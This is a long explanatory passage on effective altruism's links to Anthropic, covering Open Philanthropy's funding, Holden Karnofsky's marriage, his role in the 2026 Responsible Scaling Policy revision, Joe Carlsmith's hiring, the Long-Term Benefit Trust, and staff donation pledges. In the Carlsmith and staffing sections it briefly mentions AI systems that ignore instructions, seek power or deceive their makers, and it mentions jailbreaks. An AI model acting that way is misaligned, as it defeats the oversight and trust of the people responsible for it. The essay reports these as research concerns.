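Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million, its executive director had a vote on OpenAI's board, and two of his relatives, the Amodeis, were senior managers there. The Amodeis still lost the argument over how to run OpenAI and left. The grant may have made OpenAI somewhat more careful, but it plainly did not let Open Philanthropy or its friends decide the laboratory's direction. Open Philanthropy's links to Anthropic are much looser, so anyone who infers from them that it directs Anthropic has to explain why it would succeed there with less. One possible explanation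 is that Anthropic's founders already agreed with Open Philanthropy, but then it would not need to direct them.

### Disclosure after Anthropic's founding

Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in 2021. When Altman was dismissed two years later, the press reported that Karnofsky had left because of a potential conflict of interest, as his wife was starting a rival company. This is the clearest case of him withdrawing from decisions because of the family tie. Helen Toner, formerly of Open Philanthropy, joined the board later in 2021.

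Karnofsky stayed at Open Philanthropy and became one of its two chief executives. Anthropic raised its money by selling shares to investors, so there was no equivalent of the 2017 grant for him to approve or avoid, and the conflict became less direct. But Open Philanthropy funded much of the AI safety research and policy work outside the laboratories, including work by people who evaluate AI companies, advise governments on regulating them or criticise them in public. Some of that work could help Anthropic and some could hurt it, and Karnofsky's household now owned a stake in the company through his wife.

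In October 2023 he published an essay on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum that opens with his disclosure that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. The essay is about responsible scaling policies, in which companies commit to stronger safeguards as their models become more capable. He had spent months helping to get companies to adopt such policies, and Anthropic had published the first one the month before.

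The notice was necessary because Karnofsky was recommending an approach that his wife's company had pioneered and that some readers regarded as a way for laboratories to avoid a pause in AI development. Readers who know about the marriage can weigh his arguments more sceptically, although the marriage does not make the arguments weaker. People with no stake in Anthropic also supported the same policies.

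Such notices cover what Karnofsky wrote, but an outsider can't tell from them which grants he helped decide between 2021 and 2023, or whether colleagues handled the ones related to Anthropic. Open Philanthropy may have had strict internal rules on this, but a grant page that left out the relationships would look the same whether or not such rules existed.

He did move further from the grantmaking. He took leave in March 2023, explaining that he wanted to work directly on AI safety. The leave therefore should not be counted as recusal, though it had some of the same effect. He returned that summer to a role in AI strategy instead of as chief executive. In 2024 he became a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank in Washington, where his publications again mentioned his wife's position and the financial interest.

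Open Philanthropy had a more direct tie to Anthropic in these years than the marriage, though critics mention it less often. Luke Muehlhauser, who led its grantmaking on AI governance, sat on Anthropic's board until May 2024, when he stepped down to concentrate on his work at Open Philanthropy. The seat gave him a vote on Anthropic's decisions, which an executive's husband doesn't have, but it was one vote among several, and he had a legal duty to use it in Anthropic's interests rather than his employer's. While he was on the board, he was also choosing which AI policy groups to fund, and those groups might have wanted Anthropic regulated.

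One personal introduction with a traceable result had nothing to do with effective altruism. 凤凰网, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Dario Amodei's wife, Cami Clark, introduced him to Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and helped bring about Schmidt's investment in Anthropic's first funding round in 2021. Claims that Karnofsky's marriage shaped Anthropic before 2025 are rarely that detailed. The marriage may well have given the founders advice, contacts and early warning of what the movement's main funder was thinking, but conversations at home leave few records.

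## Holden Karnofsky's hiring in 2025 and others who came from Open Philanthropy

Karnofsky left Open Philanthropy in April 2024 and was working at Anthropic nine months later. Few people had done more to get donors to fund work on AI risk. Open Philanthropy's *Holden Karnofsky is leaving Open Phil for the Carnegie Endowment* (2024) credits him with changing his mind about global catastrophes, then shifting the organisation's priorities, and with increasing its grants from a few million dollars a year to many hundreds of millions.

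In *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace* (2024), Karnofsky wrote that he was no longer much involved in grantmaking and did not want people to think he was, especially given his marriage. But he kept his seat on Open Philanthropy's board, at least for the time being.

At Carnegie he kept promoting the kind of policy he had championed in 2023, now calling it "if-then commitments". He soon began working directly on the best-known example, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, says he began advising Anthropic about a year after it adopted the policy, which would be autumn 2024, when he was probably still at Carnegie. He joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025.

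Anthropic did not announce the hire. Karnofsky updated his LinkedIn profile, and Mathews and Goldman reported the news on 13 February. A company spokesperson then confirmed that he was a "member of technical staff", a title AI companies give to many kinds of employees, and that he reported to Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer. His job was to work on the RSP and other safety planning for highly advanced AI. Companies rarely announce such hires, though few of the people hired have Karnofsky's history with the founders.

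### Why he thinks the work is worthwhile

On the 80,000 Hours podcast in July 2025 (*Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*), Karnofsky made his case for working at Anthropic. He began by warning that he was "not exactly a neutral party", as an employee and the president's husband. He also gave the marriage as a reason for taking the job. He said that the main thing a nonprofit can offer is neutrality, that nobody would see him as neutral wherever he worked, and that he would face many of the drawbacks of being at Anthropic anyway. He did not think that everyone concerned about AI should follow him.

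His general argument was that some ways of reducing the danger are open only to a company near the front of the race. Such a company can invent safety measures cheap enough for competitors to copy. If it gains recruits by looking responsible, its rivals have a reason to look responsible too. Because it has powerful models, it can also tell the world how they behave. A few years earlier Karnofsky had doubted that any company could compete seriously and still put safety first. He now thought Anthropic was managing it, but added that "this may not last".

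Karnofsky took his model from Open Philanthropy's work on farm animals. Its grantees had stopped trying to turn people vegan and had instead asked food companies to promise to buy only cage-free eggs. Companies often gave in after a handful of protesters appeared, because the change was cheap. He called this perhaps the most successful programme Open Philanthropy had run. It left most of factory farming in place, and he was comfortable with that because the goal was to make things better rather than good. He wanted people to look for similar measures in AI that would make companies a lot safer without making them lose the race.

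Karnofsky rejected a common argument against joining the AI race, which holds that every company would like to slow down but none dares to go first, so anyone who races is part of the problem. He thought too many of the competitors either did not believe in the danger or did not mind it, and that they would celebrate and hire Anthropic's staff if it dropped out. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, asked whether competitors might at least feel less pressure to cut corners. Karnofsky replied that progress would slow, mostly because fewer talented people would be working on it. He expected only a slight slowdown even if everyone who shared his fears left the industry, and he thought their leaving would do more harm than good.

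Karnofsky's answer gives the critics part of their argument, because if progress would slow without the safety-minded people, they are speeding it up now. His case therefore depends on the safety benefits outweighing the lost time. He gave examples of benefits, such as better defences against misuse, but no way of comparing them with the lost time, and perhaps nobody has one.

Wiblin also asked him the listeners' most popular question, which was what level of capability should make Anthropic stop. Karnofsky, speaking only for himself, said he could not name one. He said he would stop if an AI could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. If the signs were unclear, he would ask what a pause could achieve and whether the world would take it seriously or laugh. Anthropic's written policy at the time did tie safeguards to levels of capability, and Karnofsky had been pushing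 since February to change it.

### The 2026 revision of the Responsible Scaling Policy

The old policy required safeguards to match a model's dangerous abilities. If a model could seriously help a novice make a biological weapon, for example, Anthropic had to have strong defences against misuse and theft of the model. Readers took this to mean the company would stop training or releasing models whenever its safeguards fell behind, whatever its competitors did.

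Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that unilateral commitment. It presents the safeguards needed to keep risk low as recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic itself promised a "Frontier Safety Roadmap" of revisable goals and regular "Risk Reports" on how dangerous its models are. If it goes ahead with a high-risk system, it has to explain why in a Risk Report and describe what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation.

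Karnofsky took "significant responsibility" for the change and wrote that he had led the work on the new version. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by a research group on AI governance, also names him as the leader. He was not at Anthropic when it made the original commitments, as Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a critical review, but he had developed the idea of such policies with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities.

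Karnofsky first argued that Anthropic had no plausible way to have the next set of safeguards ready in time without pausing, possibly for years, or slowing down so much that it amounted to a pause. Staff understood the old policy to require protection against government-backed thieves once models passed certain thresholds, which Anthropic's leaders thought could well happen within two years.

He also thought that a lone pause would persuade nobody, because being unable to prove a model safe is very different from being able to convince others that it is dangerous. In May 2025 Anthropic turned on stronger safeguards because it could no longer make a good case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after a well-funded randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He argued that a company that stopped work in that position would look deluded, and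 that its rivals would find it easier to raise money and recruit.

Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that Anthropic's models had not crossed the higher thresholds, because announcing that one had could have forced the company to pause. He did not think the company had made any unreasonable calls. Anthropic responded by removing the threat of a pause, but it could instead have let outsiders with no stake in the result decide whether a model had crossed a threshold. Version 3.0 requires external review only at a very high level of capability, and Karnofsky admitted that the bar would ideally be somewhat lower.

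He did not regard the old policy as a failure. It had got many busy departments to work together on blocking "jailbreaks", the tricks people use to get forbidden answers out of a model, and he doubted that Anthropic would have managed this without the policy. He concluded that people work hardest towards goals that are ambitious but achievable, much as a runner does better chasing a personal record than a world record.

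Critics answered him in the LessWrong comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. One wrote that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy tied the company to the mast. If the commitment had always depended on what competitors did, the critic argued, the policy should have said so. Others objected that a promise the company could rewrite whenever it became inconvenient was never a promise, and that people had chosen careers in reliance on this one. Karnofsky replied that he had seen surprisingly few specifics about who had promised what to whom. He also said that the revision had taken about a year of hard work, so the company could not simply change the policy at any time.

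Another commenter quoted Karnofsky's own report on if-then commitments, under which companies agree to delay a model if its safeguards are not ready. Karnofsky responded that the same report suggests an escape clause for when a less careful rival is close to building something more capable, and that he had always expected such policies to work mainly by leading to regulation. The record supports him on both points, but it also helps explain why people misunderstood. When he announced his move to Carnegie in 2024, he summed up his work as promoting promises to have protections ready or else pause, without mentioning an escape clause.

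Karnofsky found the complaint about politics hardest to answer. He treated the lack of appetite for strict regulation as a fact that Anthropic had to work around. His critics thought Anthropic, and Dario Amodei in particular, had helped create it by talking down the idea of a pause. They believed a company forced to drop its safety commitments should say so loudly. Karnofsky did write that "We can't leave this up to the companies" is true, but one reader was dismayed to find the sentence two-thirds of the way down a very long post.

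Anthropic has since revised the policy several times, most recently to version 3.4 in July 2026, according to its changelog. The company has not restored its promise to pause unilaterally. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's October filing as ruling out a slowdown in frontier development unless the whole industry slows down.

### Joe Carlsmith's doubts

Joe Carlsmith joined Anthropic in November 2025 while saying publicly that the company might contribute to human extinction. He has a doctorate in philosophy from Oxford and had worked at Open Philanthropy for almost seven years, eventually leading the team that studied how soon advanced AI might arrive and how dangerous it might be. At Anthropic he works on Claude's constitution, which describes how the model should think and behave.

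Carlsmith gave two main reasons for joining Anthropic. He thought that deciding what character to give a machine more capable than people was an unprecedented problem that suited a philosopher with his background. He had also been writing about AI companies from a distance for years and wanted to see for himself how they worked. He was not sure the move was right and said he would leave if it proved to be a mistake.

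Carlsmith raised an objection to his own new job. Most of the danger may come from AI systems that ignore their instructions, in which case better instructions won't help much. He gave this some weight but answered that even an obedient system could cause a catastrophe if its makers asked for the wrong thing, as King Midas did, and that the line between obeying and disobeying may be blurry. The constitution could also matter for other dangers, such as people using AI to seize power.

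He expressed much stronger doubts about the company than most employees would put in writing. He put the chance that this technology destroys humanity's future in the double digits, and he thought no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone. He also thought that neither Anthropic nor anybody else had an adequate plan for building superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, and that the best available plan was to get lucky or have AI systems solve the problem for us. He wrote that in a wiser world, nobody would let Anthropic do what it is doing.

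One reader found this incredible because the post read like a full justification for *not* working at Anthropic. But the conclusion follows if you accept a premise Carlsmith shares with Karnofsky, that some competitors will charge ahead regardless. Anthropic's disappearance would then not remove the danger, and Carlsmith thought the world would be worse off without the company. He supported a coordinated, enforceable halt to superintelligence but did not believe Anthropic should shut down alone today. He thought a time might come when it should, and wished he were more confident that it would.

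Carlsmith also considered the usual arguments against safety-minded people working at AI companies. He believed that Anthropic probably does more good than harm, but did not think his decision depended entirely on that, because a person can do useful safety work inside a harmful institution. He took seriously the worry that Anthropic already employs too much of the field's talent, which can breed groupthink and make outsiders reluctant to criticise it. He had no real rebuttal to this and said he was mostly "biting the bullet". To protect his freedom to write, he had agreed with the company beforehand that he would need its approval only for what he published about his work there.

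A commenter on LessWrong asked Carlsmith why he was taking shares when his job might one day require him to say that a model was too dangerous to release. Carlsmith replied that he would accept the shares, and the conflict of interest, for now. He mentioned the good he could do by donating the money, as well as his own security, his family and the possibility of having children.

### Influence, or a small field

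Only a few people are documented as having moved from Open Philanthropy's staff to Anthropic's. Besides Karnofsky and Carlsmith, they include Catherine Olsson, whom Levine (2019) introduced as a new member of Open Philanthropy's team on AI risk. By 2022 she was at Anthropic, researching how language models work internally. There may well be others, since job changes by junior staff are rarely reported.

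A more ordinary explanation for these moves is that Anthropic needed people who had already thought hard about unusual problems, and Open Philanthropy had been paying people to do that. Karnofsky had helped to invent the kind of policy he was hired to work on. Carlsmith had written long reports on AI systems that seek power or deceive their makers, years before most companies cared. Anthropic could have found other people by 2025, but probably not many who were better qualified for those two jobs. Shultz and other critics would instead see the moves as effective altruism extending its hold on the company.

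The later jobs of Carlsmith's former colleagues offer a rough check on whether Open Philanthropy's staff tend to move to Anthropic. Of the researchers whose work for the team he describes, Tom Davidson went to Forethought, a research nonprofit, Lukas Finnveden to Redwood Research, which studies how to control untrustworthy AI, and Ajeya Cotra to METR. They stayed in the same small field but went to different organisations, some of which check up on companies like Anthropic as part of their work.

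What the recruits did at Anthropic is better evidence of effective altruism's influence there than where they came from. Karnofsky led the removal of a commitment that many effective altruists and rationalists cared about, which would be strange if he had come to carry out the movement's wishes. Carlsmith thought he was substantially more worried about AI systems turning against people than the typical Anthropic leader or employee, so the company had evidently not just adopted Open Philanthropy's outlook.

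Still, influence can work through habits of thought, and the critics have a stronger case here than the one they usually make. Karnofsky wanted the most risk reduction "per unit of business pain", which sounds a lot like GiveWell's way of comparing charities, and his favourite precedent was the cage-free campaign. This comes close to showing that EA influenced an actual decision. But an executive who had never heard of effective altruism would also have wanted to drop a rule that could stop the company from selling its products, so we can't tell from the decision alone which kind of reasoning led to it.

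### The president's husband

The RSP is supposed to restrain Anthropic when safety and profit conflict. Karnofsky, who led its revision, is married to the company's president. One LessWrong commenter found it astonishing that people could write at length about the new policy without mentioning this. The commenter expected Dario Amodei to become a billionaire when the company went public, and Karnofsky to become one by marriage.

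Almost everyone at Anthropic owns shares, but Karnofsky's financial interest is larger than most because his wife is a founder, and founders own far more than ordinary employees. The marriage may also make colleagues hesitate to speak up when they think he is wrong about safety. He reports to Kaplan and not to his wife, which is the obvious precaution, but Kaplan founded the company with her and her brother and has to work with both of them every day. But the marriage could help too, since Karnofsky can probably give his wife, who is Anthropic's president, bad news with less fear for his job than most employees would have.

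He could not change the policy by himself. Carlsmith mentions that the amendment procedure involves approval from the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust. That is a real check, but its strength depends on whether the people approving a change have the time and expertise to challenge the person who wrote it.

When Mathews and Goldman asked about the hire, the company's spokesperson gave Karnofsky's title, manager and tasks. The statements they quote do not address his marriage or whether he recuses himself from any decisions because of it, though Karnofsky has been more forthcoming.

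In explaining version 3.0, Karnofsky wrote that Anthropic's external reviewers should be independent, with no shares in the company and no other connection that could be a conflict of interest "in reality or perception". That standard would rule him out as a reviewer of the policy he led. He expected reviewers who meet it to be hard to find, partly because so many Anthropic employees have friends in the AI safety community and may become major donors to its nonprofits.

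## Investors, trustees and donated shares

In 2021, effective altruists were among the first people to buy shares in Anthropic, and their money helped to start the company. The shares have since risen enormously in value, and the employees whom Karnofsky expected to become major donors may now give the movement far larger sums from their own holdings.

### The first investors

Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype, led Anthropic's first funding round, which raised $124 million in May 2021. Eric Schmidt and Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main funder, also invested. Anthropic announced the total but not what each investor paid.

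Tallinn is closer to the rationalists than to the effective altruists who rank charities. Yudkowsky's essays persuaded him that advanced AI was dangerous, and he later co-founded two institutes that study existential risk. In March 2023, two years after backing Anthropic, he signed an open letter asking all AI labs to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Signing it suggests that he cared about more than the return on his investment.

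Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, gave up any personal profit from their stake. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that a spokesperson told the New York Times the couple had moved it to a nonprofit in 2025. The couple have not disclosed which nonprofit.

Sam Bankman-Fried led Anthropic's second funding round, which raised $580 million in April 2022, seven months before FTX collapsed. FTX and its sister trading firm supplied $500 million of that, about four times what Anthropic had raised until then. After the fraud came out, Dario Amodei said that he had seen enough warning signs to give Bankman-Fried non-voting shares and keep him off the board. That account reflects well on Amodei, but FTX never had a director at Anthropic.

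Press reports often understate how much FTX's stake in Anthropic sold for. Mathews and Goldman give $884 million, but that sum covered only about two-thirds of FTX's 8% holding, according to BTW Media's *FTX to sell majority of stake in Anthropic for US$884 million*. Bitcoinist's *FTX offloads Anthropic shares in $450 million sale* reports that the bankrupt exchange's estate sold the other 15 million shares a little over two months later, also at $30 each, for $452 million. The two sales raised about $1.34 billion, 2.7 times what FTX had paid, and the money went towards repaying FTX's customers.

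The buyers included a group aligned with Mubadala, a sovereign wealth fund in the United Arab Emirates, the trading firm Jane Street, the Ford Foundation, and funds managed by Fidelity. The largest known block of Anthropic shares bought with an effective altruist's money was therefore sold outside the movement in 2024, at a price that valued the company at roughly $17 billion. Two and a half years later, the company was worth about $1.5 trillion.

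Anthropic's first two rounds raised $704 million, half of one percent of the $141 billion that Mowshowitz says it had raised by October 2026. That money mattered because in 2021 Anthropic had nothing to sell and expensive models to train, and Google and Amazon had not yet invested. Effective altruists and their friends can fairly claim to have got the company started, but the investors with the most leverage over it now are the ones that also supply its computing power.

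### Nine trustees

Critics also look for the movement's control in the Long-Term Benefit Trust. In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Anthropic's outside lawyers, Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), described the trust as a group of experts in AI and ethics whose power over the board would grow with time. Anthropic's executives picked the first five trustees, and the trustees have since chosen new ones in consultation with the company.

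| Trustee | Served | Main job at the time | Known EA ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neil Buddy Shah | 2023 to now (chair) | Head of the Clinton Health Access Initiative | Former managing director of GiveWell; has spoken at EA conferences |
| Zachary Robinson | 2023 to January 2026 | Head of the Centre for Effective Altruism from 2024 | Runs a central EA organisation; earlier worked at Open Philanthropy |
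| Kanika Bahl | 2023 to January 2026 | Head of Evidence Action, a health charity | GiveWell has long funded her charity |
| Paul Christiano | 2023 to April 2024 | AI safety researcher | Former technical adviser to Open Philanthropy |
| Jason Matheny | 2023 to December 2023 | Head of the RAND Corporation, a think tank | Founded a research centre at Georgetown with Open Philanthropy's money |
| Richard Fontaine | June 2025 to now | Head of the Center for a New American Security | Open Philanthropy has funded his think tank |
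| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | January to August 2026 | Head of the Carnegie Endowment until July | Karnofsky was a visiting scholar there |
| Ben Bernanke | July 2026 to now | Economist, former chair of the Federal Reserve | None known |
| Christopher Stubbs | October 2026 to now | Astrophysicist at Harvard | None known |

Matheny left to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work, and Christiano left to run AI safety at a new US government institute, according to a company notice quoted in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*. Anthropic (2026) announced in January that Bahl and Robinson had finished their terms. Cuéllar then stepped down to join the company as its chief global affairs officer. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) lists Shah, Fontaine, Bernanke and Stubbs as the trustees in late October, with one seat vacant.

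Robinson's tie to the movement is clear, since he was running its main support organisation, and Shah's is nearly as clear. Bahl's is less so, and effective altruists argued about it in 2025 after one of them cited all three remaining trustees as proof of Anthropic's links to EA. A defender of the company replied that Bahl was working in global health before effective altruism existed, and that a charity with Catholic donors is not necessarily Catholic. After looking further, the same person conceded that Open Philanthropy seemed to have been Evidence Action's main funder for many years, which made the link stronger than it first appeared.

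The grants are a substantial tie, because a charity that depends on one funder has good reason to care what that funder thinks. But they are not evidence that Bahl calls herself an effective altruist. If every grantee counted as a member of the movement, so would Fontaine, a foreign-policy specialist who, as Anthropic mentioned when he joined, had worked at the National Security Council and the State Department.

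Trustees with EA ties used to be a majority of the Trust, even without counting Bahl, but they no longer are. Four of the first five trustees had worked for EA organisations, advised them or built an institution with their money. In March 2025, two of the remaining three had such ties, or all three if Bahl is counted. By October 2026, Shah was the only trustee with such ties.

The trustees' choice of directors is better evidence of the effect of their EA ties. Robinson, Shah and Bahl were the only trustees when Jay Kreps, a software entrepreneur, joined Anthropic's board in 2024, and when Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, joined in 2025. Neither man came from an EA organisation, and Kreps arrived as Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy left. Trustees acting for the movement would have had good reason to replace Muehlhauser with someone who had similar ties to it.

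According to Anthropic, the Trust's appointees became a majority of the board in 2026, when Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, took a seat. This gave the Trust its full power over the board. Most of the effective altruists in the Trust left at about the same time.

Some people who fear an AI catastrophe have the opposite complaint about the Trust from critics of EA. Mowshowitz thinks it "continues to look like a good governance body, not an AI safety body", and adds that the founders and employees together can overrule it. Anthropic's prospectus lists AI safety first among the trustees' fields of expertise. But when Anthropic introduced Bernanke in July, it described the trustees' experience as covering global health, national security, law, policy and economics. No AI safety researcher has been a trustee since Christiano left.

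Anthropic pays its trustees only for their time, but a charity run by a trustee could still receive donations from the company's newly rich staff.

### What the founders and the company have promised

Jared Kaplan likes to tell a story about a car ride he shared with Dario Amodei when both were doctoral students, during which they discussed how a donor might research charities thoroughly enough to find the best ones. Pollard recounts that in 2025 Kaplan joked about how much "largesse" the two students had to hand out. The story is one of the few pieces of evidence that a founder other than the Amodeis was thinking about charity the way GiveWell does so early, though it is Kaplan's own recollection.

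Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares in the company. Together they hold about 1.69 billion shares, according to *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026). The nearly $80 billion in the title is based on the last private share price. At the public offering price of $83, the pledged shares were worth $112 billion.

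Nobody could make the founders keep this promise. Canelakes (2026) points out in *'Voluntary, revocable'* that Anthropic's prospectus calls the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. The founders have not settled the timing, amounts or recipients, and they cannot sell most of their shares for up to a year after the listing. The pledges still matter somewhat, because breaking them in public would be embarrassing, but they should not be counted together with shares that have already changed hands.

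Dario Amodei gave his reasons for the pledge in a January 2026 essay, warning of "a level of wealth concentration that will break society". Effective altruists would find the pledge familiar, but perhaps not his argument for it, which starts from the danger of concentrated wealth rather than from whom the money could help most.

The founders would lose little power by giving the shares away. Sataua notes that each founder keeps a say over the founders' controlling vote by holding on to 2% of the ordinary shares he or she had at the listing. Donated shares do not always take votes away from the chief executive either. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that Anthropic's filings include two irrevocable proxies that let Dario Amodei vote the shares of two charitable shareholders. Those shares therefore give the two charities no influence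 over Anthropic.

Anthropic separately announced a Public Benefit Fund in October 2026 and put 846.8 million shares, 5% of the company, into it. The board may add another 2% each time Anthropic's value rises by 50% above a baseline, which TechCrunch reported to be the offering price. The first such rise would come at about $124.50 a share.

The fund can support nonprofits or directly pay particular groups, such as workers who lose their jobs to AI. It is a wholly owned subsidiary of Anthropic, so the shares remain within the company for now. Anthropic has promised to explain later how it will govern the fund, but has not said when payments will start.

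### How the staff match works

Employees can pledge some of their shares to charity, and Anthropic adds shares of its own. People who joined between 2021 and 2024 get three shares from the company for each one they pledge, by most accounts on up to half of their equity. Those who joined from 2025 get one for one, on up to a quarter. Anthropic's filings confirm the two ratios, and early staff have kept the old terms. (Ivan Vendrov remembered a recruiter in 2022 asking for two-thirds of his equity. Either his memory slipped or the company was asking for more than it would match.)

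Suppose that two employees each have 100,000 shares and pledge as much as the company will match. With the price at $83, and ignoring tax, they would do as follows:

| | Joined in 2022 | Joined in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Employee pledges | 50,000 shares | 25,000 shares |
| Anthropic adds | 150,000 shares | 25,000 shares |
| Charity receives | 200,000 shares, or $16.6 million | 50,000 shares, or $4.15 million |
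| Employee keeps | 50,000 shares, or $4.15 million | 75,000 shares, or $6.2 million |

The employee who joined earlier gives up twice as much as the one who joined in 2025, but sends four times as much to charity. In practice the gap would be wider, because someone who joined in 2025 would have received far fewer shares.

These terms make a pledge attractive even to people who are far from being effective altruists. Under the old match, an employee gives up $1 to send $4 to charity. Anyone who values a dollar given to charity at more than 25 cents of their own money therefore gains by pledging, and the tax deduction lowers that threshold further. Canelakes reports that about half of Anthropic's staff take part. That would be about 2,600 people, and it would be a mistake to count them all as members of the movement.

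Other shareholders bear the cost, because each new share slightly dilutes their stakes. Weinberg reports in *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* that the donations appeared as a non-cash expense in figures Anthropic gave to prospective investors. The matching shares carry no votes, so they also give the charities no say in the company.

Charities have also had to wait for cash from donated shares. In early 2025, when Anthropic was worth $60 billion and its staff had no easy way to sell, Manifold Markets' *Proposal Anthropic equity swap* suggested a way to pay charities sooner. An employee would give $25,000 of stock, which the match would turn into $100,000. An outside donor would then pay the charity at once and take over its interest in the shares, to sell later. The proposal shows that people who fund AI safety already expected a lot from the match nearly two years before the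 listing.

### How the total moves with the share price

Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 on 18 November 2026 and raised $81.3 billion, a record. The shares opened the next day at $111.50, closed at $97.17 and had fallen to $87.64 by 23 November.

On the first day of trading TechCrunch estimated Anthropic's charitable commitments at $156 billion, with the shares at about $95. That was $80 billion in the Public Benefit Fund, $23 billion that staff had pledged and $53 billion in matching shares. It left out the founders' pledges. Because every part of it is in stock, the total rises and falls by about $1.6 billion with each dollar on the share price:

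| Share price | Public Benefit Fund | Staff pledges and match | Total without the founders | Founders' 80%, if they keep the pledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $83 (offering) | $70 billion | $66 billion | $136 billion | $112 billion |
| $87.64 (23 November) | $74 billion | $70 billion | $144 billion | $118 billion |
| $95 (first day) | $80 billion | $76 billion | $156 billion | $128 billion |

Within three trading sessions, the estimate fell by $12 billion, more than Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has granted since 2014. The remaining $144 billion is nearly a quarter of what Americans gave to charity in 2025.

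The estimate also suggests that most of the staff money would come from people who joined before 2025, when effective altruists probably made up a larger part of the company. Matches of $53 billion on pledges of $23 billion work out at 2.3 shares for each share pledged. If Anthropic is matching all of the pledged shares at either three for one or one for one, about two-thirds of them must be on the older three-for-one terms.

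Most employees cannot sell or give away the bulk of their shares for up to 180 days after the listing, so little of the money can move before spring 2027. Some shares will then sit in donor-advised funds, charitable accounts from which the donor recommends grants later. The law does not require these accounts to pay out a minimum each year, so money can stay in them for years after the donor has taken the tax deduction.

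### Where the money may go

Nobody has published a survey of where Anthropic's staff plan to give. According to Shultz, the writer Jasmine Sun spoke to dozens of them for the New York Times and found that the most common topic in conversations about the listing was where to send the shares in their charitable accounts. Shultz also cites a TechCrunch report that an unspecified number of employees plan to support EA-oriented groups.

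Cameron Meyer Shorb runs Wild Animal Initiative, which funds research into the welfare of wild animals. He told Pollard that he had been in touch with a couple of Anthropic employees, and he expects "quite a bit" of new support for animal advocacy. Hardly anyone outside effective altruism gives to wild animal welfare, so such donations would be much better evidence of the movement's influence than donations to AI safety, which plenty of Anthropic's staff would support anyway.

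Coefficient Giving raised its commitment to GiveWell to $1 billion in July, partly because it expected much more money for this kind of work. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, thinks it may grow a lot but does not expect it to be "overwhelmingly dominant". GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households by phone, has used investments to increase its supply of $15 handsets for people without a phone. Neither organisation claims to know what Anthropic's staff will do.

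Anthropic's own gifts so far have mostly gone to causes outside effective altruism. It pledged $50 million for nonprofits in the San Francisco Bay Area, and the first $500,000 went to a food bank, a winter shelter, the charity GLIDE and the firefighters' toy programme. An effective altruist who accepted the usual estimates of how much good bed nets do would not have funded a local toy programme first. Anthropic has also committed $200 million to studying and addressing AI's effects on jobs, and $150 million to placing early-career workers in nonprofits to help those organisations use AI. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that at least one of the founders would soon donate to Trump Accounts, a savings scheme for American children.

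The gift closest to effective altruism's concerns is $40 million to Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards. But that is political spending, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in which AI laws pass.

### Who will pay the people who check on Anthropic

As the listing approached, some effective altruists began to worry about how the money would affect the groups that test AI models, study their dangers or campaign for regulation. Many of these groups rely on a few donors who take AI risk seriously, and Anthropic's shareholders may soon be the richest of those donors. A group that depends on them has a reason to soften findings that could hurt the share price.

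If most donors happened to prefer research Anthropic can use, such as tests that feed into its safety policy, to campaigns for an enforced halt, the groups doing that research would grow and the campaign groups would struggle, even if no donor asked for or intended this. People who make this argument compare it to a drug company funding the institute that tests its drugs. The drugs may work and the researchers may be honest, but the institute finds it harder to announce that a drug has failed because it depends on the company's money.

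Funder bias is a worse problem in AI safety than in malaria prevention because nobody can count the catastrophes that a safety group has prevented. A malaria charity can count nets and deaths, so a biased funder's mistakes will eventually show up in the data. AI safety donors have to rely on expert opinion, often from people who work at the same companies or know those who do.

Suspicion also does harm even if nobody has done anything wrong. If safety groups depend on Anthropic shares for funding, OpenAI can dismiss any criticism from them as coming from its rival's allies. Lawmakers who know little about AI would have trouble telling whether that was fair.

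Anthropic's staff are not a bloc. Some dislike the company's recent policies, and a few may fund the campaigns that trouble it most. But they share a workplace, friends, sources of advice about giving and an interest in the company's success, and that may be enough to tilt their combined donations in its favour.

A second reply is that AI safety has other funders. Governments, including Britain's, now pay for their own AI safety work, and older foundations with no stake in Anthropic have started to fund the field. These sources could reduce the problem considerably if they grow as fast as Anthropic's donors do. Matching that growth would be hard, even if only a small part of the more than $70 billion in staff pledges and matches goes to AI safety.

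One proponent of the conflict-of-interest argument has said in advance what would show it to be right or wrong, which few others in this dispute have done. The proponent predicts that, if the argument is right, by about 2031 more than 40% of the money for AI safety nonprofits will come from Anthropic shares, and groups that recommend binding limits on AI companies will have grown more slowly than other groups. The argument would be wrong if most of the money comes from outside the industry and the groups' findings have led to binding limits on Anthropic. The proponent admits that slow growth could have other causes.

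The remedy effective altruists mention most is to separate donors from grantmakers. Donors would pay into a common fund, independent staff would choose the recipients, and no donor could reward or punish a particular group. This would protect a safety group from one angry donor. It would work less well against anger shared by many donors, because the fund's staff know where their money comes from and need the donors to give again next year.

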